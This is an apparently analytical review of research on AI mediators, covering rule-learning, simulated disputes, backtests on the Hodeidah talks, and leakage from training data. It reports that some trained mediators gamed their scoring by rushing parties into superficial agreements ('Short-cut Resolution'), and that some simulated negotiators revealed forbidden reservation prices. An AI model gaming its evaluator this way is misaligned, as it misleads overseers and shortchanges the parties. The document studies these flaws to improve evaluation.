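The researchers had first adjusted the judge to match human raters, reaching a kappa of 0.70. The final rulebook had 53 rules. On 736 moments from conversations GUIDE had not learned from, the judge preferred GUIDE's choice to the one made under the researchers' instructions 61.4 percent of the time, with ties counting as half. Many of the successful rules cover when the facilitator should keep quiet, for instance during a fast exchange or just after one participant has asked another a question. The most successful ones cover what the facilitator should do when someone leaves the group, which is to say who has left, cancel any agreement that no longer works, and give the others a way to finish.

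Liu and colleagues then used the rulebook with 154 new groups in 462 live conversations. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and the facilitator spoke about a quarter less often. They describe the task results as preserved, but among groups that agreed on a team in the money game, the share that also agreed on a valid division fell from 84.6 to 76.8 percent. With so few groups, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2. The rulebook no longer included a reminder that the money must be split in whole numbers, which may explain some of the fall. The two sets of groups also came from separate studies, without random assignment, and the second set expected less of an AI facilitator from the start.

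For mediators, the rulebook is probably more useful than the score. A UN envoy can read 53 rules, delete the bad ones and see which rule led to a suggestion. They can't do this with a fine-tuned model's weights. GUIDE learned from about 300 conversations. A team with notes from 14 sessions could also try the method, but with so few sessions, mediators would have to judge each proposed rule themselves.

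The evidence has the usual gap, however, because no participant answered GUIDE's alternative responses during training and the judge had to guess what would have followed. The judge also assessed each moment separately, which Liu and colleagues warn ignores how people feel after a long silence from the facilitator. The participants were strangers paid $15 for about an hour's conversation. Unlike many peace negotiators, they had no constituents to face afterwards and never met the facilitator separately.

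### AgentMediation: real disputes, invented talks

In the Chinese study of civil disputes, Chen, Li and colleagues began with 330 real cases published by China's Supreme People's Court. The published cases give the background, the legal basis and the method of resolution, but leave out what people said in mediation. Peace archives have much the same gap. The researchers' main aim was to create the missing conversations for these civil cases. In their system, AgentMediation, language models play the disputants and the mediator through five stages, from opening statements to a final proposal. They generated more than 14,000 mediations.

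To check the simulation's realism, legal experts wrote their own reconstructions of 20 cases and compared them with the simulated versions on 18 points. On most points they usually had no preference. They preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in ten cases and the experts' version in two, but on the mediator's fairness they preferred the experts' version in five cases and the simulated one in two. Both versions were invented because the real conversations are confidential. The comparison therefore shows that the simulation resembles what legal experts imagine, which is a lower standard than resembling what disputants do.

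The simulated parties are also very agreeable unless told otherwise. Without instructions about their behaviour, all of them accepted the final proposal in 82 percent of cases. The rate fell to 29 percent when the researchers told one party to put its own interests first, and to 11 percent when they told every party to do so. A mediator trained on the default parties would learn that almost any reasonable proposal succeeds, much as it would from an archive missing its records of failed negotiations. Extra rounds of bargaining made little difference, whereas in a real peace process, events on the battlefield between rounds may change a party's position.

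The researchers built AgentMediation to study mediation and did not train a mediator with it. A developer could use it to train one, and could replace the civil disputes with conflicts from PA-X, using the records to set out each side's history and opening demands. The developer would need to choose the reward carefully. When a model judged the simulated parties' satisfaction, its kappa with human experts was only 0.358, and the experts agreed with one another no better (0.344). The model's agreement with the experts was much higher, at 0.672, when it judged the risk that the dispute would end up in court.

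An AI mediator that practises only against language models may learn phrases that persuade them but would not persuade an armed group's commander. Experienced negotiators could play the parties in some sessions, with orders to stall, lie about their instructions and walk out. If the mediator's success rate drops sharply in those sessions, the developer will know that it has learned to handle simulated parties rather than to mediate the dispute.

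## Testing a system on past negotiations

Before using an AI adviser in live talks, a mediator would want to see how it performs on past ones. In a backtest, the developer gives the system only the information a mediator had on some past date and asks for advice, then compares the answer with expert opinion or with what happened next. Backtests are easy to do badly because the system and the people who judge it may already know how the talks ended.

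### How to run a backtest

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a case and a date, preferably at random from a list of negotiation rounds that includes the failures.
2. Collect the documents the mediator could have had on that date, and nothing from later.
3. Write the question and the marking guide before anyone sees an answer.
4. Put the question to the system several times, and to experienced mediators who have the same file.
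5. Remove clues to who wrote each answer, shuffle the answers, and have at least two experts rate each one.
6. Report the results with a margin of error that allows for several questions coming from the same peace process.

The date on which a file stops matters as much as the choice of case. If every file stopped on the eve of an agreement, a system could score well by always assuming that a deal was close. The file should also exclude memoirs, even their accounts of events before that date, because hindsight shapes them.

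For the fourth step, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) recommends comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The third condition is the most relevant to an AI adviser, since a mediator may ignore its good suggestions and accept its bad ones. Hindsight can also bias the human answers. Anyone who has worked on Yemen knows what happened there after 2018, so the developer should recruit some mediators who specialise in other regions.

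Blind rating has already worked on a small scale. In *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), language models and human annotators chose and wrote a mediator's next message in 50 written disputes. Raters who didn't know whether a human or a model had produced each answer gave the models strong marks, often higher than the humans'. For peace talks, the raters should mark each answer before they read how the case ended. They should also guess which answers came from a machine, because the rating isn't really blind if they can usually tell.

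The number of peace processes the questions cover affects the margin of error, which can change the conclusion. Suppose raters prefer the system's answer to the mediator's in 72 of 120 comparisons, or 60 percent. If the comparisons were independent, the margin would be about 9 percentage points, and the system would look better than the mediators. But if the questions came from 12 peace processes, ten from each, and results within a process had a correlation of 0.3, the 120 comparisons would be equivalent to only about 32 independent ones. The margin would then be about 17 points, and the system might be no better than the mediators. Asking three questions about each of 40 processes would keep the total at 120 but reduce the margin to about 11 points.

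### Hodeidah on 12 December 2018

Yemen's government and the Houthis agreed on terms for Hodeidah on 13 December 2018, so a developer could freeze the file on the 12th. It would include the Security Council's 2015 demand that the Houthis withdraw from the areas they had seized, the rules for UN inspection of ships, and the Houthis' offer that June to give the UN a role in running the port. It would also include recent reports on the fighting and, with permission, the mediators' notes from that week in Sweden. The question might be:

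*Draft terms for the city and port that both delegations could accept tomorrow. Mark any phrase that the two sides might read differently, and say what you would do about it.*

The simplest way to score the draft would be to compare it with the final text, the *Hudaydah Agreement*, published by the UN envoy's office (OSESGY). The agreement made "local security forces in accordance with Yemeni law" responsible for security in the city and ports. It also gave both sides at most 21 days from the start of the ceasefire to finish moving their forces out of the city.

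Matching words is a poor way to test a draft of a legal text. The first sentence of the security clause has 28 words. A draft that changed only "local" to "government" would match 27 of them, but the Houthis would have rejected it.

More importantly, the final text was not a model answer, because the two sides read it differently. The government took "local security forces" to mean the police and coast guards from before 2014, under its own interior ministry, while the Houthis took it to mean the forces already there, which included many of their supporters. Crisis Group (2019), a conflict research organisation, considered both readings defensible and called the disagreement the main political obstacle to carrying out the deal.

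When the parties reached the deal, Yemen's foreign minister declined to say whether only state forces would take over, The National reported. On 29 December the Houthis announced that they had redeployed from the ports. They seemed simply to have given their supporters uniforms and called them local security forces, according to Crisis Group, and the UN general in charge of monitoring refused to verify the withdrawal. A UN-monitored withdrawal finally took place in May 2019. Coast guard units from Houthi areas took over, and the government complained that the Houthis had merely "rebadged" their fighters, Crisis Group reported.

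A system scored on how closely it matched the clause would get full marks for repeating a phrase that helped delay a three-week withdrawal by months, and lose marks for specifying which police units would take over and who would command them.

Deducting marks for every vague phrase would also be wrong. According to the Middle East Institute, the UN envoy, Martin Griffiths, chose "strategic ambiguity" after an earlier attempt at talks failed. The delegations accepted the deal at the last minute under intense outside pressure, and a more precise clause might have prevented any agreement.

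A better marking guide would give separate marks for noticing that the phrase can be read two ways, predicting how each side would use it, suggesting a more precise version, and judging whether that version might lose a delegation's consent. A system that kept the vague phrase but gave the mediator a plan for handling the first dispute over it could still earn full marks.

Coded data can't replace the expert raters. PA-X's coders filed the clause under armed forces and entered "No specific mention" for police, although the government had the police in mind. A developer who used those codes as the answer key would mark down a system that correctly recognised a dispute about policing.

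### When the model knows the ending

The most valuable mark in the Hodeidah test is for spotting the problem with "local security forces", but it is also the easiest to earn from memory. Training text from 2019 or later probably includes reports of the dispute, so if a model trained on it warns the mediator about the phrase, nobody can tell whether it analysed the wording or recalled the reports. Most of the evidence on this problem, called leakage, comes from forecasting, where researchers often test models on questions whose answers are already known.

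In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways a test on past events can reveal its answers. Sometimes a system can infer the answer from the question itself. Suppose a test in 2026 asks whether a ceasefire will last until 2030. The developer can already know the answer only if the ceasefire has collapsed, so a system that knows it is being tested on past events can say "no" without knowing anything about the war. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, had this flaw. They propose using only questions whose answer would already be known whatever the outcome.

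Search engines are another source of leakage. Even when a search returns only old pages, present-day knowledge affects which ones it ranks highest. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, though it became world-famous only with Covid-19. A search for old articles about Hodeidah could similarly rank those about its coast guard higher.

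Date-limited searches also return pages with information from after the date limit. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran such searches for about 390 forecasting questions. At least one page contained important later information for 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41 percent on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. In one case, a search limited to before November 2021 returned a missile-tracking page from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches until 2023. In another, the later information appeared only in a list of related stories beside an article from 2016.

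El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much these pages helped a model, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored about 0.11 with the pages that leaked most and 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages. The researchers had picked questions for which a search had found the answer, so the average effect would be smaller. Still, a developer who trusted the date filter could have mistaken a nearly useless forecaster for a good one.

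Leakage from the model's own training is harder to find. Developers usually compare the model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after each model's cutoff, so memory could not have helped. The check still flagged four of the five, because they did better on the earlier questions. A model knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse for later events even if it has memorised no answers.

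Zhang and Stadie also explain why a faint memory does so much damage. Let P be the forecast the model would make honestly, Y the outcome, and w the weight that the model gives to what it remembers. The forecast it actually makes is

(1 − w)P + wY.

This reduces the error from P − Y to (1 − w)(P − Y). The Brier score squares the error, so the leak lowers the score by a share of 1 − (1 − w)², which is 75 percent when w = 0.5. For example, a model that gives a 30 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.49 without the leak. If partly remembered news raises its forecast to 65 percent, it scores about 0.12.

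Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same mixture of text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions included the outcomes for the first copy and had them removed for the second. The first copy's advantage grew with the number of documents per question, reaching 0.063 on the Brier score at 64 documents. The advantage was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest. Remembering outcomes therefore helps most with surprises, such as a breakthrough after two years without talks, which are also the cases where a mediator would most value good advice.

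Researchers can measure leakage if they know a model's cutoff precisely. Without leakage, performance should change gradually with the date of the questions, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5. They found no significant leakage in five other models at the dates they tested, though they could have missed smaller effects. The GPT-5.5 estimate used 399 questions from within 90 days of the cutoff. PA-X has only about 15 agreements for every 90 days of 2025, which is far too few for this method.

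### Which remedies work

**Disguising the names** is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work well. In *TradeVerse*, Banerjee and Dasgupta (2026) built a benchmark from the records of 1,170 trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), in which one country objects to another's trade rules. They hid the names of all countries, along with related adjectives and the names of national agencies, and asked six models which of 68 countries was answering the complaint. Four were right more than 90 percent of the time, and the best reached 93 percent. Hiding all the names made the task hardly any harder than hiding only one, so the models must have recognised the country from the products, measures and legal arguments.

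A model would probably recognise Hodeidah just as easily, because few Red Sea ports handle most of a country's food imports during a siege. The developer could change the sea, the cargo and the besieging army, but these facts explain why the parties behaved as they did, so changing them would turn the test into an invented dispute. *SoCRATES* (2026), for example, starts from real conflicts but gives the parties fictional names and an artificial history.

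Disguise may protect lesser-known conflicts a little better. With every name hidden, all six models were worse at recognising countries outside the West, by 7 to 17 points. A developer can also ask the system to name the case after it has answered, and should report the result for that case separately if it succeeds. A system that can't name the case may still vaguely remember it, and the formula above shows that a vague memory is enough to distort a score.

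**A model trained only on older text** avoids the problem if the dates on the text are right. Paleka and colleagues warn that stated training cutoffs are unreliable and that the only firm limit is a model's release date. If a developer relies on a stated cutoff instead, they suggest leaving a gap of a few months between it and the first test question. The developer would need a model released before 13 December 2018 for the Hodeidah test. BERT, which the Yemen researchers used to measure the parties' positions, was released shortly before that date, but it can't draft an agreement.

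Someone could train a new model only on text from before that date. But as Zhang and Stadie point out, a model whose knowledge stops there can't stand in for the current one that a mediator would use. It could still help compare methods. If giving the older model a library of past agreements improves its drafts, the improvement can't have come from training data about 2019.

**Unpublished archives** work well for questions about the talks themselves. A model's training data may include the creation of Yemen's presidential council in 2022, but public sources don't show what each delegate said about the idea in a private session four years earlier. The notes that Arana-Catania and colleagues analysed would make a good test. A developer could hide the mediators' own list of 18 issues and see how many the system finds, or ask which parties changed their position between 2018 and 2019. The published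 study includes an extract about the presidency, so the test should avoid that discussion. If International IDEA agreed, the notes could serve as a sealed archive. Leakage would remain a problem for questions about how the talks ended, because the outcome is public.

**Cases that are still unfolding** are the only complete protection against a system already knowing the outcome, because nobody knows it yet. The developer gives the system's dated answers to a third party and waits. In December 2025, a developer could have asked whether the Security Council would close its mission in Hodeidah. In January, the Council voted to end the mission on 31 March, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of UN Mission to Support Hudaydah Agreement* (2026). A developer could ask new questions about Yemen now. In August 2026, the UN envoy, Hans Grundberg, warned of the largest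 increase in military activity since the 2022 truce, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Envoy Warns of Return to Full-scale Conflict in Yemen* (2026).

The drawback is that answers come slowly. A question about whether both delegations will attend the next round may take weeks to answer, and one about whether an agreement lasts takes years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model. The developer should therefore save the whole file on the day of the question, including frozen, dated copies of the web pages, which El Lahib and colleagues recommend. A later model can then take the same test, as long as its training ended before the answer was known.

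For now, unpublished notes are the best material for testing how well a system reads a negotiation, and negotiations still under way are the best for testing its forecasts. Disguised records of past cases should only supplement them.

### Existing tests on real diplomacy

Very few benchmarks use real diplomatic cases. Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 records, mostly research papers, published between 2018 and April 2026. They found 12 that evaluate AI for foreign policy. Seven of these use strategy games such as Diplomacy. The other five cover military decision support, wargames, territorial disputes and reactions to international events. The 12 don't include *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), which uses real drafts and votes from the UN Security Council, so the true number is a little higher.

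One of that benchmark's tasks is to predict whether the Council will adopt a draft resolution. The best model tested, GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.597. This measure averages the success rates for adopted and rejected drafts, so a model that always predicts adoption gets 0.5. Newer models may do better. But GPT-4o scored poorly even though many of the votes were probably in its training data, so leakage doesn't guarantee a high score.

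TradeVerse is closer to negotiation, because the same countries return to the same dispute for an average of six meetings. In one case, China complained three times about Turkish tariffs on electric cars. Turkey at first said only that officials were discussing the matter, but by the second meeting it defended the tariffs as protection for a young industry. In the benchmark's hardest task, the model reads everything up to the last meeting and writes the responding country's final statement.

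The best model's statements scored 23 out of 100 for word sequences shared with the real ones. Banerjee and Dasgupta conclude that the models write fluent, diplomatic statements with little of the specific content. The measure may also explain some of the low score, since a country can express one position in many ways. A more useful result is that five of the six models wrote statements closer to the real ones when they could read the earlier meetings as well as the last one, so they were using the history of the dispute. However, these meetings have no mediator.

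Other measures of similarity can overstate how much two texts agree. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 analyse a real, anonymised humanitarian negotiation and compared its analysis with one by practitioners. The average similarity was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. But they measured similarity with the same general method as the Yemen study's distance measure, and that method can miss disagreement between texts that use the same words.

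None of these benchmarks tests a system on what a mediator should do next in a real peace process. A first version of such a test could be small, with perhaps 40 processes and three questions on each, though finding 40 usable files would probably take longer than running the test.

### What history can score

Pozniak and Sania argue for testing a system on narrow tasks instead of giving it a single score for diplomacy. The table follows this approach for the Hodeidah negotiations, with a question for each skill.

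| Skill | Question for the system | How to score it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Who was inspecting ships bound for the port? | Against the documents | The system answers from memory and ignores the file |
| Issue spotting | Which unsettled points could stop the withdrawal? | Against the mediators' notes and later disputes | The system remembers the later disputes |
| Position tracking | How had each side's view of who should guard the port changed? | Against dated notes | The notes omit private meetings |
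| Forecasting | How likely is it that both sides will withdraw within 21 days? | Brier score over many such questions | A single outcome says very little |
| Draft quality | Write the clause on security. | Blind ratings by experts | Raters reward a familiar style |
| Effect of another move | Would the Houthis have accepted a list of named police units? | No answer exists | Opinion passes for evidence |

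The skills near the top of the table are the easiest to score but the least like mediation. Good scores on them would still justify using a system to search and summarise a team's notes. Testing forecasting skill takes many questions, because a system that gave the withdrawal a 20 percent chance could have been wise or lucky. Experts' ratings of drafts show which drafts they like, but experts can share mistaken beliefs about what parties will accept.

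However good the archive, a backtest can't score the last row, which concerns how the parties would react to a new proposal. Suppose every rater prefers the system's clause with the named police units. The Houthis might have signed it or walked out, but the file contains only their reaction to the clause that Griffiths offered. Sometimes the notes show that a delegation had already refused something similar. That is useful evidence, but the delegation may have changed its mind within days. To see reactions to a new proposal, a developer has to present it to people or simulated parties.

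## Testing a system on simulated disputes

In a simulated dispute, language models play the parties. A developer can run the same dispute with and without an AI mediator and compare the outcomes, which is impossible with historical records. Simulations are also easy to repeat, so a developer needs only computing time to produce the hundreds of cases required to compare two methods.

Repeating a simulation many times can't make up for a narrow set of disputes or unrealistic parties. Hundreds of runs of one dispute measure precisely how a mediator performs in that dispute with those simulated parties, but reveal little about how it would perform in other disputes or with other parties.

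### SoCRATES: 40 disputes, 4,800 runs

*SoCRATES*, a benchmark that researchers in South Korea published in June 2026, is the most thorough of the simulations described here. An AI agent searched the web for real public disputes in eight domains, and GPT-5.4 rewrote each as a scenario with invented names. Each scenario has up to four topics, each with a short list of possible outcomes. Each party has a private goal, a fallback if the talks fail, and 100 points divided among the topics by importance.

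One scenario is adapted from the long fight over closing Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a Manhattan hospital. In it, a hospital operator and a state regulator negotiate over emergency care, investment in neighbouring hospitals, protection for staff, and whether the operator's chief executive should apologise publicly. The real dispute also involved unions, residents and the hospitals that would receive the patients. The standard scenario leaves them out, so the mediator never has to decide whom to invite.

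DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, plays the parties. Before each statement, it writes a thought that the other side and the mediator can't see. A run ends when everyone agrees, when a party walks out, or after 100 turns. The researchers ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs failed. They continued until they had 40 scenarios, five in each domain.

They then ran every scenario under 15 conditions. One was the standard version. In three others, the parties competed, avoided the conflict or accommodated each other. One added a third party, and another made the background about five times longer. Three paired calm and volatile parties in different ways, and six paired American, Chinese and Korean cultural profiles, though everyone spoke English. Each of eight models mediated all 600 combinations of scenario and condition, for a total of 4,800 runs, each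 compared with an unmediated run.

After each party's statement, the mediator can speak once or stay silent. It can't adjourn the talks or meet with one side alone, both of which human mediators often do.

### What a consensus gain of 34 percent means

DeepSeek-V3.2 also scores the results. For each topic, it finds the turns that deal with it and rates the parties' agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them across topics. If S₀ is the final score without a mediator and S₁ the final score with one,

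consensus gain = 100 × (S₁ − S₀) / (1 − S₀).

If agreement rises from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, the mediator has closed 0.2 of the 0.6 gap to full agreement, a gain of 33 percent. On the original scale, the average rating has risen only from 2.6 to 3.4, so the parties may still be far from signing a deal.

The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged a gain of 34.4 percent. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite followed with 33.0, and Qwen3-30B came last with 15.7.

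| Domain | Average gain of the eight mediators | Best mediator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| Healthcare | 35.6% | 48.6% |
| Environment | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| Business to business | 24.5% | 34.6% |
| Public policy | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| International | 22.2% | 33.8% |
| Legal | 19.0% | 41.2% |
| Within organisations | 16.6% | 29.5% |

The international figure is the most relevant to peace talks, but it comes from only five scenarios, with 15 versions of each per mediator. If results from versions of the same dispute have a correlation of 0.3, a mediator's 75 international runs provide about as much information as 14 independent runs. Results for single domains look erratic. Qwen3-30B, the weakest mediator overall, had the highest gain in healthcare and a negative gain in transactions.

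The formula also gives losses more weight than gains when the parties were already close to agreement. Suppose a mediator raises agreement from 0.4 to 0.6 in one dispute and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 in another. Average agreement is unchanged, but the two gains are +33 and −200 percent, which average −83 percent. Compared with the standard condition, gains fell by 19 to 64 points when the parties competed, as expected, but they also fell by 14 to 67 points when the parties accommodated each other. The formula may partly explain this second, more surprising drop. Accommodating parties probably come close to agreement on their own, so even a small disturbance by the mediator lowers the measured gain sharply.

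In the standard condition, chance may inflate the mediators' scores. A scenario that settles without mediation in 20 percent of runs still has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of failing three times in a row and entering the benchmark. If the researchers then compare the mediated run with one of those failures, as their description of the standard condition suggests, a mediator that never spoke would appear to settle the dispute 20 percent of the time. Typical gains in that condition ranged from 24.5 to 55.8 percent, well above the averages across all conditions. The other conditions had their own unmediated runs, but the researchers also designed them to be harder, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to chance.

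Talking more often didn't help the mediators. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, which had the two lowest average gains, spoke after almost a third of the parties' statements, compared with 23 percent for the two best mediators. The many rules about keeping quiet in GUIDE's rulebook are consistent with this.

### Who keeps the score

The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings of two human experts, who marked 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. The term "experts" overstates their experience, because they were graduate students and not professional negotiators, although a researcher with training in diplomacy supervised them. Correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a system that always scored one point too high could still reach 1.0.

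DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the parties, judges the outcome and is one of the eight mediators, so it might favor arguments like its own. To check this, the researchers had Qwen3-235B score the same conversations, and it ranked the mediators similarly on consensus gain (a rank correlation of 0.79). When Qwen3-235B played the parties for three of the mediators, the sizes of the gains changed, but those mediators mostly did poorly under the same conditions as before.

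The two commercial mediators were small, cheap models. One, GPT-5.4-mini, is a smaller version of GPT-5.4, which wrote the scenarios but did not mediate. Stronger models than any of the eight are available in December 2026, so the 34.4 percent figure applies only to the models tested and is not an upper limit for AI mediation.

### ProMediate: good advice with no visible effect

SoCRATES builds on an earlier test, *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used six negotiation exercises that Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation sells for teaching. Each exercise has several parties and topics. Claude Sonnet 4 played the negotiators. GPT-4.1 mediated with either simple instructions or "social" ones, which told it to look for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication before choosing a strategy.

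They measured consensus change, which is the average agreement in the last ten turns minus the average in the first ten. Unlike consensus gain, it can be positive without a mediator, so the mediator's contribution is the difference between the columns. Each figure below is an average over 30 conversations, in percentage points.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Social mediator |
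|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The social mediator increased agreement by about 4 points when the parties competed, but both mediators lowered it when the parties avoided difficult topics. The drop may be a fault of the measure. Parties who avoid conflict settle the easy issues first, and a mediator who raises the hard ones will bring out disagreements that a lasting settlement has to deal with.

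Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each intervention addressed the problem at hand, and found a correlation of only 0.01 between the ratings and the change in agreement over the next five turns. They suggest that entrenched parties reject even excellent suggestions, and that good mediation sometimes makes things worse before they improve. Noise could also explain the low correlation. When the SoCRATES researchers tested ProMediate's scoring method, its scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings, and random error in a measure pushes any correlation towards zero.

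Even so, the result is a warning for backtests, because a suggestion that experts rate highly may change nothing in the room.

### CC-Mediation: learning when to speak

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can identify when to intervene in a dispute. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,661 short conversations in which people from two countries plan something harmless, such as a present for a friend, and argue over their values. Six models were given ten-turn conversations and had to pick the turn at which a mediator should intervene. The right answer was always between turns 3 and 8, so a random guess among those six turns would be right about 17 percent of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from 11 to 36 percent. After fine-tuning on 1,503 of the conversations, three small models reached 98, 97 and 92 percent on the rest.

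Developers should be suspicious of an improvement that large. The "right" moment is the turn at which the researchers' program gave one speaker a hidden instruction to start the conflict. For two of the three types of conflict, the instruction included phrases that the speaker had to use word for word. In one example, the speaker says "deep down, we are all the same" and adds that it's a small world after all. A model can learn to detect lines like these without learning anything about mediation.

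The conversations also make the untrained models' mistakes look more reasonable. Most of their wrong answers were too early. In one conversation, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore start to disagree at turn 4 about whether heavy drinkers make good neighbours, but the scripted conflict comes at turn 6. A human mediator might well have spoken at turn 4 or 5, which the benchmark would have marked as an error.

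Lee and colleagues offer evidence against simple memorising. They trained new versions of the models without some of the conversations, then tested them on those conversations. With a whole subject or the five most common scenario texts removed, the two larger models still found the right turn at least 95 percent of the time. With every conversation involving China, Canada or Japan removed, their accuracy fell to 84 and 79 percent, and the third model's fell to 39. The researchers conclude that the models depend on cultural context and not on a template. But the same program inserted the conflict in every conversation, including those removed from training, so the tests can't rule out that the models learned to recognise how that program inserts conflict.

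One could check the benchmark with a simple program that picks the first turn containing one of the stock phrases. If the program also scored above 90 percent, the benchmark would be testing phrase recognition. A better test would use real talks, with experienced mediators marking where they would have spoken. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that fine-tuning taught the models to find a planted conflict.

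### Online flame wars

In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) started from real arguments, collecting 737 hostile Reddit threads, and simulated only the reaction to the mediator. Twelve models assessed each argument and wrote a calming message. A language model then scored the answers out of ten, using criteria that other models had proposed and people had checked. The averages ranged from 7.81 to 8.41, which is too narrow a range to separate a good mediator from a mediocre one.

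For six of the models, a simulator also wrote the users' next replies. Li and colleagues report that mediation made these replies less toxic but hardly less argumentative. Their results table has no figures for the threads without mediation, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The paper also names two different models as the simulator. Its comparison of the models with human mediators is more informative. The models wrote messages that were harder to read and much longer, and they asked fewer questions.

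### Do simulated parties behave like people?

Many simulated parties, like the default ones in AgentMediation, are too easy to please. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 972 published Chinese mediation cases as dialogues and used them to set up simulated disputants. Its trained mediator settled 91 percent of the test disputes, and still settled 68 percent when its strategy was chosen at random at every turn. The same model wrote the messages in both versions, so sensible wording may account for some of the random version's success. But the parties are probably giving way too easily if random strategies work that often.

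Other simulated parties walk away too often. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared 248 conversations between people playing a buyer and seller in a dispute with 250 simulated ones from each of four models. They matched the models' personalities and priorities to those of the human group. Gemini-2.0-Flash walked away from 53 percent of its disputes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from almost none, whereas about one in five of the human disputes in that collection end without a deal. A developer could therefore make the same mediator look much better or worse by choosing a different model to play the parties.

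The simulated parties also expressed more anger than people did. By the researchers' measure, GPT-4.1 expressed about 60 percent more and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than twice as much. People varied more, with some staying calm throughout and others losing their tempers. A mediator trained on the simulated parties would get plenty of practice with moderate anger but little with a delegate who says nothing for an hour and then starts shouting.

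Language models also concede differently from people. In the price negotiations that *LLM Rationalis?* describes, people conceded in short bursts and then held firm. GPT-4.1-mini, as a buyer, conceded steadily and hardly ever held firm. Several models playing the seller revealed the lowest price they would take, although their instructions forbade it. A mediator tested on parties like these would not need the private meetings in which real delegations slowly show what they can accept.

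SoCRATES excludes the easiest disputes by keeping only those that failed three times. It also checked that DeepSeek-V3.2 follows instructions about temperament. People comparing pairs of conversations identified the party instructed to be more volatile 87 percent of the time. This shows that the model follows the instruction, but not that it behaves as a volatile person would.

Gains in simulation may also shrink when people take part. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people argue as the seller against a simulated buyer. The talks failed in 47 percent of disputes with an AI mediator and 54 percent without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

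### Does consensus mean a good peace?

Even if the simulated parties were perfectly realistic, a high consensus score wouldn't guarantee a good settlement. A scorer that measured agreement would probably have given full marks to Hodeidah's clause on "local security forces". And if two simulated parties agree to terms that harm other people, those people aren't in the simulation to object.

Another problem is that SoCRATES averages scores across topics without weighting them by how much each matters to the parties. Suppose the parties agree completely on three of four topics but not at all on disarmament, to which each has given 70 of its 100 points. The talks would score 0.75, but only 0.30 if the topics were weighted by the parties' own priorities. The researchers acknowledge that they leave out satisfaction, fairness and trust, which are harder to score reliably.

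A mediator trained on such a score can learn to exploit it. In what Wei and colleagues call "Short-cut Resolution", their mediators sometimes hurried the parties into a superficial agreement that left some claims unanswered. The model that judged whether a dispute had ended accepted these agreements. The researchers caught the problem by also tracking how each party's attitude changed during the conversation. This measure correlated fairly well (0.74) with experienced mediators' judgements of success.

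For peace talks, a developer could add two inexpensive checks. The first is to compare each party's result with what it would get without a deal, so that a mediator gets no credit for persuading the weaker side to accept less. The second is to give the agreed text to experts who haven't seen the conversation and ask each what it requires. If their answers differ, the simulated parties may have agreed on the wording but not on its meaning.

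### Calibrating the parties with talk records

Records of real talks could make simulated parties more realistic, even where they are too few to train a mediator. Kwon and colleagues offer a method to copy. Two human conversations also differ from each other, so they first measured that natural variation and then checked whether simulated conversations stayed within it:

gap = | average D(human, human) − average D(simulated, human) |.

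The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two conversations have the same mix of behaviour and 1 when they have nothing in common. For the mix of appeals to interests, rights and power, pairs of human conversations differed by 0.127 on average. The gap was 0.018 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.103 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had the smaller gap for anger, so a model that imitates people well in one respect may do it badly in another.

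A developer with notes from peace talks could apply the same idea in four steps:

1. Mark the refusals, concessions, threats, walkouts and reopened points in the notes.
2. Give each simulated party what the real delegation knew before a session, and run the session many times.
3. Compare how often, and when, each behaviour occurs in the simulated and real sessions.
4. Adjust the instructions or change the model until they match, then check the result on sessions that played no part in the adjustment.

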